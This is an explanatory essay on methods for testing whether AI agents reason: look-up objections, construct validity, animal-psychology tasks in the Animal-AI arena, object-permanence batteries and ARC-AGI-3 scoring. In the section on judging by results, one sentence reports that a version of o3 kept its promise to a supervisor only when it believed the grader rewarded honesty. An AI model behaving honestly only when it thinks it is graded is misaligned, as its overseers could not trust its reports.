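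Block argues that the machine only has to be logically possible, since he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. He is answering the objection that it could never exist because there are too many possible conversations. If there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful 20-word sentences, a deliberately arbitrary figure, and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe.

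That reply is fair, but the size of the list matters a great deal when testing a real machine. If the questions are varied and hard to predict, no machine could store all the answers, so good replies are strong evidence against pure look-up. They are weaker evidence against what Mitchell, borrowing a term from the AI researcher Subbarao Kambhampati, calls approximate retrieval. A language model may answer a question it has never seen by piecing together similar answers from its training data.

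### A program that plays only chess

By the working definition, a chess program that searches ahead reasons about chess. Unlike Block's machine, it represents the position and the rules, works out where possible moves lead, and chooses among the results. Its programmers never thought of most of its moves. Redesigning the pieces on the screen doesn't affect the moves it chooses, but moving one pawn can change them completely.

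A high score at chess does not show that a program can reason about anything else. Hernández-Orallo points out that computers surpassed humans at chess in the late 1990s but took another 20 years to reach human level at Go, using completely different methods. A test confined to chess gives no evidence that a program can learn another board game, though it is natural to expect this because a person who plays chess well usually can.

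### Performance and competence

An agent may also reason correctly and still fail a test because it cannot see or move well enough. Psychologists distinguish competence, the ability itself, from performance, what the subject does in a particular test. Mitchell gives the example of Jean Piaget, who observed that babies younger than about nine months do not search for hidden objects, and concluded that they do not understand that the objects still exist. Many later psychologists have argued that babies this young do understand this, but forget the object or cannot coordinate the movements needed to reach it.

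Adults show the same gap. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* mentions experiments in which adults had to get something out of a tube with a trap. Some avoided the trap even when it was on top of the tube, although they knew that things do not fall upwards.

Mitchell's group found similar failures in AI models. In ConceptARC, a set of visual puzzles, the solver has to work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The models o3, Claude and Gemini did badly when given the puzzles as images, but they sometimes stated the intended rule and then failed to apply it for unrelated reasons, such as misjudging the size of the grid.

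A long task can also make a capable system look worse than it is. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes tests that put several easy problems into one item and give credit only if every answer is right. A model that gets 95% of simple additions right would score only about 60% on items with ten additions each, although the arithmetic is no harder.

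A control task helps to separate the possible causes of a failure. If an agent fails a task that requires planning a route around a barrier, the tester can check whether it reaches a visible goal that requires the same turns but no planning. If it fails there too, the tester can learn little about its planning from the original failure. Success on the control task makes it less likely that the agent failed the original task because it couldn't see or move well enough.

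### Construct validity

The term "construct validity" comes from psychology, where a construct is something that nobody can measure directly, such as reasoning ability. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) lists several aspects of construct validity. For example, a test's content should represent all the important parts of the ability, and its scores should correlate with scores on tests of similar abilities, and only with those.

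*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) considers tests of mathematical reasoning. If benchmarks such as MATH, FrontierMath and AIME 2024 all measure it, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others. Scores on these benchmarks should also correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on tests of something else. Such correlations are some evidence that the benchmarks measure reasoning, but scores on two tests can also correlate because the same shortcut works on both.

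Freiesleben compares three accounts of what makes a test valid. On the causal account, the ability must exist and differences in it must cause the differences in scores. On the inferential account, the evidence must support the conclusions that people draw from a score. On the network account, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955, an ability is defined by its place in a network of related abilities and tasks, and test scores must show the expected relations. Freiesleben prefers the network account for language models, partly because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an inner attribute.

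The network account suits claims about patterns of ability, but correlations cannot establish a causal claim such as "the agent succeeds because it reasons". Freiesleben answers that a causal structure, if there is one, should produce systematic correlations, so finding them is at least a necessary check.

When scores do not fit the expected pattern, the test or the theory may be wrong. Some studies, for example, suggest that language models have strong reasoning but very weak working memory, which would be surprising in a person. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) takes the same view of models that do well on reasoning benchmarks but struggle with tasks in invented languages. It argues that the benchmarks are probably missing something, because the invented-language tasks require abstraction that is sensitive to meaning, and much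 of what people call reasoning involves such abstraction. This is plausible, though the invented languages might also be hard for an unrelated reason.

### Testing tasks and testing abilities

Human test scores support broad conclusions partly because human abilities tend to be correlated. Hernández-Orallo warns that psychologists may have grouped quite different things under one ability only because they occur together in people. A machine could have some of these things without the others.

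He therefore recommends testing abilities instead of tasks, as he did in the subtitle of *Evaluation in artificial intelligence* (2017). An ability is what allows a system to acquire skills and take on new tasks. He lists 14 abilities, counting two as separate if a system could conceivably master one while failing at the other. He concedes that it is hard to build a test that measures only one ability in every kind of test-taker, and suggests linking each test to several abilities.

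Zhou and colleagues put a similar idea into practice. They note that the language model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition, but that this average does not help predict which problems it will solve. Their method rates what each test item requires on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a particular field, and then estimates the level a model can reach on each scale. If a model's levels on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and an item requires 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its level on the second scale is too low.

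The researchers tried this on 15 language models and 63 tasks. Many benchmarks required abilities that their designers had not meant to test, or lacked items at some levels of the ability they were meant to test. The ratings predicted success on new tasks and benchmarks better than methods based only on the text of the questions. This is good evidence that ability scores are useful for prediction, but the scores still summarise successes and failures, so two systems that work in different ways could have the same profile.

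### What a better test needs

In 2020 the AI researcher Matthew Crosby set out five requirements for a test of whether machines can think. He expected such a test to be a useful marker, but not infallible. The table also gives his assessment of Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation.

| Demand | What it means | The imitation game |
|---|---|---|
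| Relevant | Passing requires the ability in question and few unrelated ones | Depends on the judge, since small talk takes little thought |
| Expansive | The test covers as many aspects of the ability as possible | Could include any written question, but covers only what the judge asks |
| Solvable by known thinkers | Beings that clearly think can pass, and few others can | Sets the standard at average human performance, which excludes about half of all people |
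| Unpredictable | Developers cannot prepare the answers in advance | Works if the judge's questions are hard to foresee |
| Useful to research | Working towards a pass teaches researchers how to build the ability | Inspired progress in AI, but had not led to thinking machines |

A test that meets only some of the demands can give badly wrong results. Crosby's example is a test for very large prime numbers that checks only whether they are odd. Oddness is relevant, but far too many numbers that are not prime would pass. Beating the best human Go players is also a poor test of thinking. It fails the demand about known thinkers, because most people who can think could not do it, and a specialised program can.

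Researchers need to report more than accuracy, even when a test is well designed. Mitchell lists four checks that most studies of AI systems leave out. Researchers can check consistency by asking the same question again, and robustness by varying the problem in ways that would not affect a person's answer. They can check generalisation by using other benchmarks for the same ability. The fourth check is of mechanism, or how the system reaches its answers.

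Mitchell and Martha Lewis checked robustness with puzzles about strings of letters. For example, if *abc* changes to *abd*, the usual answer for the analogous change to *pqrs* is *pqrt*. They then specified an invented alphabet, either by rearranging some letters or by replacing letters with symbols. If *t* and *w* swap places, *w* comes after *s*, so the answer becomes *pqrw*. Using symbols changes the surface of the puzzle, and rearranging letters changes a relation between them, so these variations test both parts of the working definition. People solved the variations about as well as the original puzzles, but GPT-3 and the later GPT models in the study did much worse.

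How a model reaches an answer can matter even when the answer is right. Mitchell's group also gave o3 and other models the ConceptARC puzzles as text, with numbers standing for colours, and asked for the rule behind each answer. When the models produced the correct grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. The models' other rules often relied on details such as the numerical values of the colour codes. Accuracy alone would have overstated how often the models had found the intended rule. This comparison assumes that a model's stated rule reflects how it got its answer. Mitchell argues that it does, because the rules almost always matched the models' grids, but this is indirect evidence.

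### Could simple learning explain everything?

Animal psychologists have long faced a similar problem. Morgan's canon, named after the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan, holds that when several explanations of an animal's behaviour are plausible, one should prefer the one that uses "lower" mental faculties. That explanation is usually associative learning, in which an animal links one event with another or repeats actions that have brought reward. A sceptic can often make such an explanation fit, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the view that researchers can construct one after the fact for every experimental outcome.

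Many philosophers reject the canon as a general rule, arguing that "lower" has no clear meaning and that simpler explanations are not always more likely to be true. Others defend it as a point about evolution, since older abilities should be more widespread among animals. That defence does not apply to artificial agents. Testers have a different reason to take simple explanations seriously, because agents have so often turned out to use shortcuts. This justifies testing for a shortcut, but not assuming that there is one.

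An account that can be made to fit any result after the fact predicts nothing. Michael Tomasello and Josep Call raised a similar objection in the debate over whether chimpanzees understand what others see and know. They argued that the hypothesis that chimpanzees have this understanding explained all the experiments together, while sceptics needed a separate behavioural rule for each one. Likewise, someone who doubts that an artificial agent is reasoning should name the shortcut they think it uses and predict what it will do on the next changed task.

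The training method does not determine what the finished policy does. Reward can strengthen a policy that looks ahead as well as one that follows walls. Reinforcement learning grew out of research on animal learning, but this does not mean that its agents can only have habits.

### A difference of degree

The line between a shortcut and reasoning may not be sharp. One rule for the height puzzle might work for three people but not for five, while another might work for any number of people but only with the words "taller" and "shorter". Once we have described where each rule fails, calling one "reasoning" and the other "a shortcut" would add little.

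According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alex Taylor and colleagues recommend studying a subject's errors, limits and biases, which they call its signature, as well as whether it succeeds. In the height puzzle, an agent that works through the links one by one should make more mistakes as the list of people grows. If half the puzzles say "shorter" throughout, an agent that always gives the first name would be right about half the time, however long the list. Results like these support claims about which changes an agent can handle, and up to what point.

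### Shortcuts in the new test

A test that rules out one shortcut may contain another. Mitchell illustrates this with a 2007 study of whether babies prefer helpful characters. The babies watched a puppet try to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. Almost all the babies then reached for the helper. The researchers ran control experiments to rule out simpler preferences, such as liking upward movement.

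In 2012 another group, led by D. Scarf, noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill in the helping scenes but not in the hindering scenes. When the group changed which scenes had bouncing, the babies' preferences changed too. J. K. Hamlin, the original study's first author, replied in 2015 that the new scenes might have hidden the climber's goal. In 2024 a much larger study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

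No single experiment could have settled this, because each one ruled out only the explanations that its designers had thought of. Researchers should become more confident that an agent reasons when others look for a shortcut and fail to find one. Mitchell complains that such follow-up studies are rare in AI, where reviewers often dismiss them as lacking novelty.

### When only results matter

For many purposes, it does not matter whether a machine reasons. Lecture slides from AEPIA (2014), the Spanish association for artificial intelligence, describe a pragmatic view that machines can do tasks without being intelligent. If a factory's parts always come from the same source, a reliable held-out score is enough. A mathematical proof that passes a sound checker is correct regardless of how the machine found it.

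How a machine reaches its results matters when conditions may change or nobody can check each result. The late version of OpenAI's o3, for instance, usually kept its promise to a supervisor only when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Judging a machine by its score is therefore sound for claims about results under known conditions, but it does not justify calling the machine a reasoner.

### Looking inside

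If the question is about process, examining the process directly may be better in principle. Block's argument supports this, since only the workings of his machine would reveal that it isn't intelligent. In practice, Freiesleben notes, researchers have mostly identified mechanisms for narrow tasks, such as handling facts about Paris or adding numbers. These are still far from a mechanism for reasoning in general.

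Even when researchers find a clear pattern inside a network, they need a behavioural test to show how it affects what the agent does. The CoinRun agent's reward predictions suggested that its goal was to reach the wall at the end of the level, but when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it.

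## Tests borrowed from animal psychology

For more than a century, psychologists have inferred what animals understand from behaviour alone, because animals cannot explain their choices. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell quotes the developmental psychologist Michael Frank, who compares children to an alien intelligence and suggests that methods for studying children can help researchers test language models. Since 2019, researchers have rebuilt many animal experiments as virtual tasks for reinforcement-learning agents.

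### How the experiments work

Most of these experiments put food where an animal can get it only by using the ability being tested. The hard part is ruling out other ways of getting it. *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual precautions.

Before the test, the experimenter lets the animal explore the apparatus and find food there with nothing in the way. Otherwise, the animal might fail because it is frightened or does not expect food. The experimenter then presents a problem that the animal has never met and records its first attempt, because on later attempts it could succeed just by repeating whatever brought food before.

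The experimenter also removes cues that give the answer away. In a maze with food at the end of each arm, an animal that avoids the arms it has emptied may remember them, or it may smell the food that is left. If it still avoids them when the smell is masked, memory is the more likely explanation. The experimenter also tests the same ability in several set-ups that look different and require different movements, because a habit that happens to work in one should fail in another.

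Reinforcement-learning researchers long tested agents on tasks they had already practised. They also often reported a score without examining how the agent behaved. Crosby and colleagues add that AI researchers tend to avoid tasks that look like toy problems, even ones that AI cannot solve. One example is the cylinder task, where food lies inside a transparent tube with open ends. The animal has to resist going straight for the food and walk round to an opening.

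### Food that rolls out of sight

Suppose an agent faces two identical walls, one on its left and one on its right. It cannot move until a ball of food has rolled from the centre and disappeared behind the left-hand wall.

A simple reward-chasing rule would be to turn towards anything food-coloured on the screen and move forward. Once the ball is behind the wall, that colour is gone from the screen, so an agent following the rule finds the food only by chance. An agent that tracks objects still represents the ball's position, so it goes to the left-hand wall and looks behind it.

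One success would not show that an agent tracks objects, because an agent that always turns left would also succeed whenever the ball went left. The tester therefore sends the ball to each side equally often. An agent that picks a side at random has a 1 in 256 chance of choosing correctly eight times in a row.

An agent might also head for the last place it saw the ball, without representing anything behind the wall. To rule this out, the tester can switch the lights off while the ball is still in the centre and switch them on again once the ball is out of sight. If one wall is too low to hide the ball, the agent can infer that the ball is behind the other. Experimenters have used similar set-ups with chicks a few days old, replacing the food with an object the chicks had imprinted on, and the chicks appeared to know where the object must be.

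### The Animal-AI competition

Crosby and colleagues built a virtual arena called Animal-AI for experiments of this kind. The arena is a small walled square that can hold ramps, transparent barriers, tunnels, pushable boxes and food, all obeying simple physics. The agent sees the arena as pixels from its own position. It can move forward or backward and turn left or right. Green food ends the episode, while yellow food adds to the reward without ending it.

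In the 2019 Animal-AI Olympics, entrants could build any training arenas they liked from these objects, but they never saw the tests. When they submitted an agent, a private server returned only the number of tests the agent had passed.

The 900 tests consisted of 300 tasks in 12 categories, with three slightly different variants of each task. An agent passed a test if its total reward was above a pass mark, usually set so that the agent had to collect as much food as possible within the time limit. For comparison, Crosby and colleagues hand-coded an agent that adds up the colours on the left and right halves of the screen, then steers towards good food and away from bad.

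Sixty teams worked on their agents for four months, and most teams used deep reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of tests passed. The average covers only the entrants that beat the hand-coded rule overall, and the best scores in different categories may belong to different agents.

| Category | What the tests involve | Hand-coded rule | Average entrant | Best entrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
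| Introductory | Getting food and meeting each kind of object | 56.7 | 61.0 | 75.6 |
| Y-mazes | Choosing between two visible options | 72.5 | 76.3 | 88.4 |
| Detours | Going round a barrier to reach food | 0.0 | 17.5 | 31.1 |
| Radial mazes | Visiting several arms without repeats | 7.4 | 30.5 | 51.9 |
| Spatial elimination | Working out where unseen food must be | 0.0 | 14.3 | 25.9 |
| Delayed gratification | Waiting for a larger reward | 32.1 | 29.0 | 50.0 |
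| Support and gravity | Predicting where falling food will land | 40.7 | 30.6 | 44.4 |
| Object permanence | Finding food that went out of sight | 0.0 | 8.0 | 25.6 |
| Numerosity | Choosing the larger amount of food | 41.1 | 40.7 | 50.0 |
| Tool use | Moving objects to get at food | 0.8 | 3.4 | 9.5 |
| Weak generalisation | Earlier tasks with new colours or odd layouts | 26.7 | 35.0 | 54.4 |
| Internal models | Earlier tasks with the lights going off | 28.9 | 40.5 | 57.8 |

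The hand-coded rule provides a baseline for interpreting the entrants' scores. The best entrant passed 88.4% of the Y-maze tests, but the rule, which had no memory and did no learning, passed 72.5%. On object permanence, the best entrant passed only 25.6% of the tests, but chasing visible food never worked there, so even this score required more than that. On tool use, every entrant passed fewer than a tenth of the tests.

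In the support and gravity category, the average entrant did worse than the hand-coded rule. Many agents did not recognise food in the top half of their field of view, apparently because they had trained mostly with food on the ground. The rule did not have this problem because it counts colours anywhere on the screen. Someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that the agents did not understand gravity, when many of them had not noticed the food.

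Denys Makoviichuk won the competition with an agent named Trrrrr, which used PPO. He ran the agent on his own tests and changed its training arenas and rewards to correct the problems he saw. For instance, he gave it a small reward for moving upwards so that it would seek out ramps. This helped on some tasks, but on one where food had dropped into a hole, Trrrrr circled on a large ramp instead of searching for the food.

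### Children and agents on the same tasks

A test that animals pass in a laboratory may be much harder as a video game. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* examined this by comparing 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 agents from the competition on 40 of the tasks, four from each of ten levels of difficulty. On average, the children scored 61% of the maximum possible points and the agents 34%.

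The two groups did about equally well on the two easiest levels, which involved going to food and choosing between rewards. The children did significantly better on the other eight levels. At least six children passed each task, so none of the 40 tasks was impossible.

One task put food behind a transparent barrier. Trrrrr and the runner-up, ironbar, drove into it and kept pushing towards the food, much as the hand-coded rule would have done. Two other tasks rewarded agents for waiting. Only ironbar passed the ordinary version, and only Trrrrr passed the version in which the lights went on and off. A researcher who used just one of the waiting tasks would have concluded that one agent had self-control and the other did not.

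The agents also did significantly worse when the researchers recoloured the walls, floor and ceiling of a simple arena, although the colours were irrelevant to reaching the food. The paper is inconsistent about which recoloured task it used. Its results section describes a simple navigation task, but its discussion refers to a task called an escape maze elsewhere in the paper. If the comparison used the maze, the layout may explain part of the drop. Trrrrr coped with the simple recoloured arena, so the weakness did not affect every agent equally.

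The test conditions somewhat favoured the children over the agents. Children had twice as long for each task, because five adults in a pilot study had failed several tasks under the agents' time limits. They also did the tasks in a fixed order from easy to hard and could learn as they went, while the agents could not. Practice or extra time may therefore explain at least some of the children's lead on the harder levels.

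The researchers excluded any child or agent that failed two of the four easiest tasks. This removed 7 of 59 children but 24 of 54 agents, so it probably narrowed the gap between the two groups. The children played at home without supervision, and some may have had help. Their scores depended more on video game experience than on age, which suggests that the test partly measured skill with the controls.

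### Later agents

The 2019 scores describe agents from that year. In *The Animal-AI Environment* (2025), Voudouris, Slater and colleagues present a newer version of the arena with additional objects, such as buttons and food dispensers. They test two newly trained agents on all 900 tests, one using PPO and the other using DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a world model.

Both agents trained for 25 million steps on one variant of each of the 300 tasks, so they had already practised a third of the tests. Even so, DreamerV3 would have come 25th among the 64 agents in the 2019 ranking, and PPO 61st, one place below an agent that acts at random. Trrrrr also used a version of PPO, trained for about 70 million steps in arenas that its developer had designed. The same algorithm can finish first or nearly last depending on its training, so one agent's poor score is weak evidence of what reinforcement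 learning can do.

Crosby and colleagues published the tests after the competition, so newer agents can train on them. Some researchers now use them only as training tasks. *Match or Replay* (2026) trains agents on four Animal-AI tasks and plots their success on the same four, to compare learning methods rather than test agents on unfamiliar problems.

Language models can also control an agent in the arena. Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the 40 tasks the children had played. After each image, the model wrote a short script such as "turn 90 degrees, go forward 10 steps". The models passed some tasks on the two easiest levels and very few on the harder ones. They scored below the children and never outscored the ten best agents from 2019. Adding a worked example to the prompt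 made no notable difference.

The scripts may have held the models back. A model that turned 180 degrees in one move saw nothing on the way, so it could miss food 90 degrees to its right. Models often lined up almost correctly with the food, walked just past it and had to turn round. They could write at most 30 scripts per episode, whereas children and the 2019 agents could adjust their movements continuously. The models also began each task afresh, so unlike the children they could not learn from one task to the next.

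*Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?*, presented in 2025, reports that models of the time performed near chance on several classic tests of animal cognition. Many of the tasks came in both text and image versions, so difficulty steering an agent cannot explain all of these failures.

Models have improved a great deal since then. In *AgentGarten* (2026), agents built on pretrained models play hide-and-seek in a simulated world, seeing only camera images. They began using ramps to get into shelters after about 10 games. Earlier agents, which learned from scratch by playing against each other, needed about 100 million games, even though they received exact information about the objects around them.

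This is an impressive practical result, but it would not satisfy an animal psychologist. The models had already learned what ramps are for, and their training data may even have included accounts of the earlier experiment. After each round, the agents also wrote advice for the next round's agents, so later successes were not first attempts.

In BuilderBench, agents build structures from blocks in a simulator. Some of the strongest language models of March 2026 still struggled with its hard tasks that require exploration, according to Princeton's *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction*, so success in one virtual world evidently does not guarantee success in another.

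### Objections to the tests

Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists still disagree about how animals and infants keep track of hidden objects. It is therefore unclear how a chick finds the screen that hides an object, and passing the same test does not show that an agent is reasoning.

The tests can be useful without agreement on how animals solve them. Animals and children solve many of them, so an agent that fails lacks something they have, even if nobody can yet say what it is. Researchers can also investigate an agent far more thoroughly than a chick, because they can reset it, change one object and run the same test a thousand times.

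A bigger problem is that poor perception or clumsy control can hide an ability, as happened with the agents that overlooked food near the top of the screen and with the children. Human infants can pull a string to bring an object closer at around 42 weeks, but the 6- to 10-year-olds did badly on the Animal-AI versions of this task. The virtual tool was too big to see all at once, and players couldn't pull it, so they had to push it while facing away from the food or reverse into it. The children's poor results therefore don't show that they understood less than infants.

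The same caution applies to recent models. *BabyVision* (2026) tests basic visual skills such as telling shapes apart and following a line. In its pilot study, the strongest model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, was about 20% behind six-year-olds. A model with this weakness could fail a test of object permanence because it failed to track the ball while it was still visible.

Passing a single task is also weak evidence that an agent has the ability being tested, as the two tasks about waiting show. Both problems are reasons to use a battery that combines several tests of the same ability with control tasks.

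### Easier versions of the same task

Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used such a battery. In the cup task, food falls into one of three walled areas, and the agent must commit to one ramp because it cannot get back out. In the hole task, food falls into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes in the floor. In the rolling task, food rolls to one side, sometimes with the lights off. Each task has a control version in which the food stays visible because the walls are transparent or missing, or the holes are shallow.

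The tasks also rule out different shortcuts. Going to where the food was last visible works in the cup and hole tasks, but not when the lights go out before the food rolls away. Going behind the largest wall often works in the rolling task, but the cup task has three equal walls and the hole task has none.

The researchers tested 30 children aged 4 to 7, five PPO agents and five DreamerV3 agents. They also wrote a simple program, the rule-follower, that approaches visible food, avoids danger and steers round walls, but has no memory of food it can no longer see. The table gives the percentage of tests passed by the children, the rule-follower and one of the DreamerV3 agents.

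| Task | Children: visible | Hidden | Rule-follower: visible | Hidden | DreamerV3: visible | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cups | 47.2 | 60.8 | 41.8 | 11.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Holes | 70.8 | 69.2 | 58.0 | 3.9 | 70.4 | 5.7 |
| Rolling | 70.8 | 68.2 | 68.4 | 48.6 | 40.6 | 21.4 |

The children did about as well when the food was hidden as when it was visible. In the hole task, the DreamerV3 agent matched the children when the food was visible, so it could evidently see the food, reach the right hole and drop in. Its much lower score when the food was hidden therefore suggests a problem with tracking. In the cup task, the agent failed almost every time even when the food was visible, so its score of zero with hidden food doesn't show whether it could track the food.

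The rule-follower still passed nearly half of the rolling tests with hidden food, probably because there are only two sides to search. Without this baseline, a score of 40% on those tests might have looked like evidence of object permanence.

The control tasks do not rule out unfamiliarity as a cause of some of this DreamerV3 agent's drop, since it had trained on the visible versions and not on the hidden ones. Two other DreamerV3 agents trained on 300 of the hidden tests and still passed fewer than 6% of the hidden hole tests. But all the agents trained for only 2 to 10 million steps, and training did not always help. The agent in the table passed 18% of the basic tasks, while another that had trained only on those tasks passed 80%.

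Reinforcement learning can produce agents that remember hidden objects. In *Towards mental time travel* (2021), an agent watched objects pop out of three boxes one at a time, turned away, and then had to go to the box containing a particular object. An agent with an improved memory learned to do this even with a 30-second delay after each object, while an agent with a more standard memory stayed near chance after twice as much training. The successful agent had practised this kind of task extensively, so its score is evidence that it can remember hidden objects, but not that this ability carries over to new problems.

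Testers can also check the test battery by running it on agents whose abilities they already know. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) used 30 artificial agents written for a set of object-permanence tasks. They included "fraudsters", which lacked object permanence but behaved in sophisticated ways that resembled it, and "Achilles heel" agents, which had object permanence but were weak in some other respect. A method that credits a fraudster with object permanence, or attributes an Achilles heel agent's failures to the wrong weakness, will probably make the same mistakes with trained agents, whose true abilities are unknown.

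## Measuring how fast an agent learns an unfamiliar task

A test of finished skill gives the same score to two agents that play a game equally well, even if one needed a billion steps of practice and the other a few hundred. To compare how fast they learn, the tester has to start each agent on a task it has never seen and count how much experience it needs before it succeeds.

### Intelligence as efficiency

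The AI researcher François Chollet argued for such tests in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). In his view, skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can reach almost any level of skill by supplying enough training data or building in enough knowledge. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the weights he gives to different tasks and ways of learning them, a task counts towards a system's intelligence in proportion to

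$$\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}.$$

Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it takes in while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the solution goes beyond that experience. Chollet defined these quantities using the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, which nobody can compute in general. Testers therefore cannot calculate the ratio, but they can use it as a guide when designing tests.

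Chollet's own test, now known as ARC-AGI-1, consists of coloured-grid puzzles like those in ConceptARC. It limits experience by giving only a few worked examples of each puzzle, and limits priors by relying only on "core knowledge", such as the idea that objects persist and can collide. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a person needs about 30 seconds for a typical puzzle and about five minutes for one from its 2025 successor, ARC-AGI-2. Chollet co-founded the Foundation to run these tests. In both versions the solver receives all the evidence at the start and never has to try something to find out what happens.

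### An agent trained to adapt

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes DeepMind's adaptive agent, AdA, which was designed to learn by trying things out. AdA acts in a simulated three-dimensional world where objects can combine into other objects. The rules for combining them differ from task to task, and some are hidden from the agent.

DeepMind trained AdA on a vast number of these tasks, giving it several trials at each one and letting its memory carry over between trials. In this setup, an agent gets the most reward by using the early trials to discover the rules and the later ones to exploit them. On held-out tasks designed by hand, AdA improved within minutes, about as quickly as people did. Its network's weights did not change during these tests, so everything it learned about a task was in its memory.

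The test tasks still had the same physics, kinds of object and form of rule as the training tasks. AdA had learned how to learn within one very large family of tasks, so its results show little about how it would handle a game built on different principles.

### Games without instructions

The Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test that. A small studio built its games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press one of a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Language models are told in their prompt that they are playing a game and should win, but not what winning means.

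Each game is a series of levels. The first is easy and shows the player roughly how the game responds. Later levels combine what the player has learned with new mechanics, so an agent that got through level 1 by luck will probably get stuck. The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that the games were different. If one program could solve two games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar.

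Other checks were meant to rule out success by chance. Programs played the games at random for up to a million steps, and the designers aimed for levels that random play would solve no more than once in 10,000 attempts. The designers accepted a higher rate on the opening levels.

The Foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models and another 55 for its competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and share few mechanics with them, so they are an out-of-distribution test for any agent that has practised on the public set.

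For comparison, the Foundation recorded 486 members of the public making 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game, once and without instructions. The Foundation kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this rule and doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all.

The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If five people finished a level in 8, 10, 12, 20 and 31 actions, the baseline is 12. People who gave up do not count, so the baseline is more demanding than an average player's performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the Foundation's logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

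### The scoring formula

Let h<sub>l</sub> be the human baseline for level l and a<sub>l</sub> the number of actions the agent took to complete it. The score for the level is

$$S_l=\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2,$$

and a level that the agent doesn't complete scores 0. For a game with n levels, of which the agent completed the first k, the score for the game is

$$E=\min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right).$$

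The second fraction is a weighted average of the level scores, with level 5 counting five times as much as level 1. The first fraction is an upper limit, so an agent cannot make up for unfinished levels by being very fast on the others. The final score is the average of E over all the games.

Suppose an agent completes the first four levels of a five-level game.

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
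|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | 1.32 | 3.97 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 50 | not completed | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 8.03. Dividing by the total weight of 15 gives a score of 53.5%, below the upper limit of 10/15, or 66.7%. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper is inconsistent about the maximum score for levels completed very quickly. Its formula caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, which allows a level score of 1.32, but its text gives the maximum as 115%. With a maximum of 115%, the agent would score 50.1%.

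Squaring sharply lowers the scores of slow agents. An agent that completes every level of every game but takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores only 25%, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that an agent solved 60% of the games. The Foundation also stops an agent once it has taken five times the baseline number of actions on a level, since it could then earn at most 4% for that level. The Foundation considers the effect of this cutoff on scores negligible, although an agent stopped on level 2 also loses any chance at the later levels, which carry more weight.

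Only moves in the game count as actions. A model can reason for any length of time between moves, or run its own tools, without lowering its score. The formula therefore measures how much experience of the game an agent needs, but not how much computation it uses. In September 2026 one model's best run on the 55 semi-private games cost $18,817, or about $340 a game. The Foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved.

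### From under 1% to 100%

The Foundation held a trial competition with six games in the summer of 2025. The winner, from Tufa Labs, used reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the screen, and scored 12.58%. The runner-up built a map of the screens it had reached. The Foundation describes both methods as informed search, which explores as many actions as possible to try to find a win.

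When the full benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best language model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the semi-private games. The table tracks scores on those games under two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model sees, remembers and may do. The standard harness is the same for every model, while the provider adapter uses the memory features each company built for its own model.

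| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

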